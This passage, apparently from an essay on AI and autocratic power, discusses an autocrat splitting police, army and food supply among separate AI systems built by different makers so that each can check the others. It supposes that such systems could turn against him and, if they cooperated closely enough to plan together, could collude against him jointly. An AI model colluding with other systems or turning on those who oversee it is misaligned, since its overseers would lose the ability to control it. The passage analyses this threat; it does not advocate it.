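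He could reduce this risk by dividing the apparatus, as rulers have often divided their armies. One system could run the police, another the army and a third the food supply, each from a different builder. Rost expects that several systems checking one another would help with both resilience and non-domination. If the police system turned against him, the autocrat could order the army's system to stop it, without understanding either. But the campaign in the province worked because the flour, the buses and the job offers were parts of one plan. Systems that guarded against each other would be less able to make such a plan, and if they cooperated closely enough to make it, they might also be able to turn against him together.
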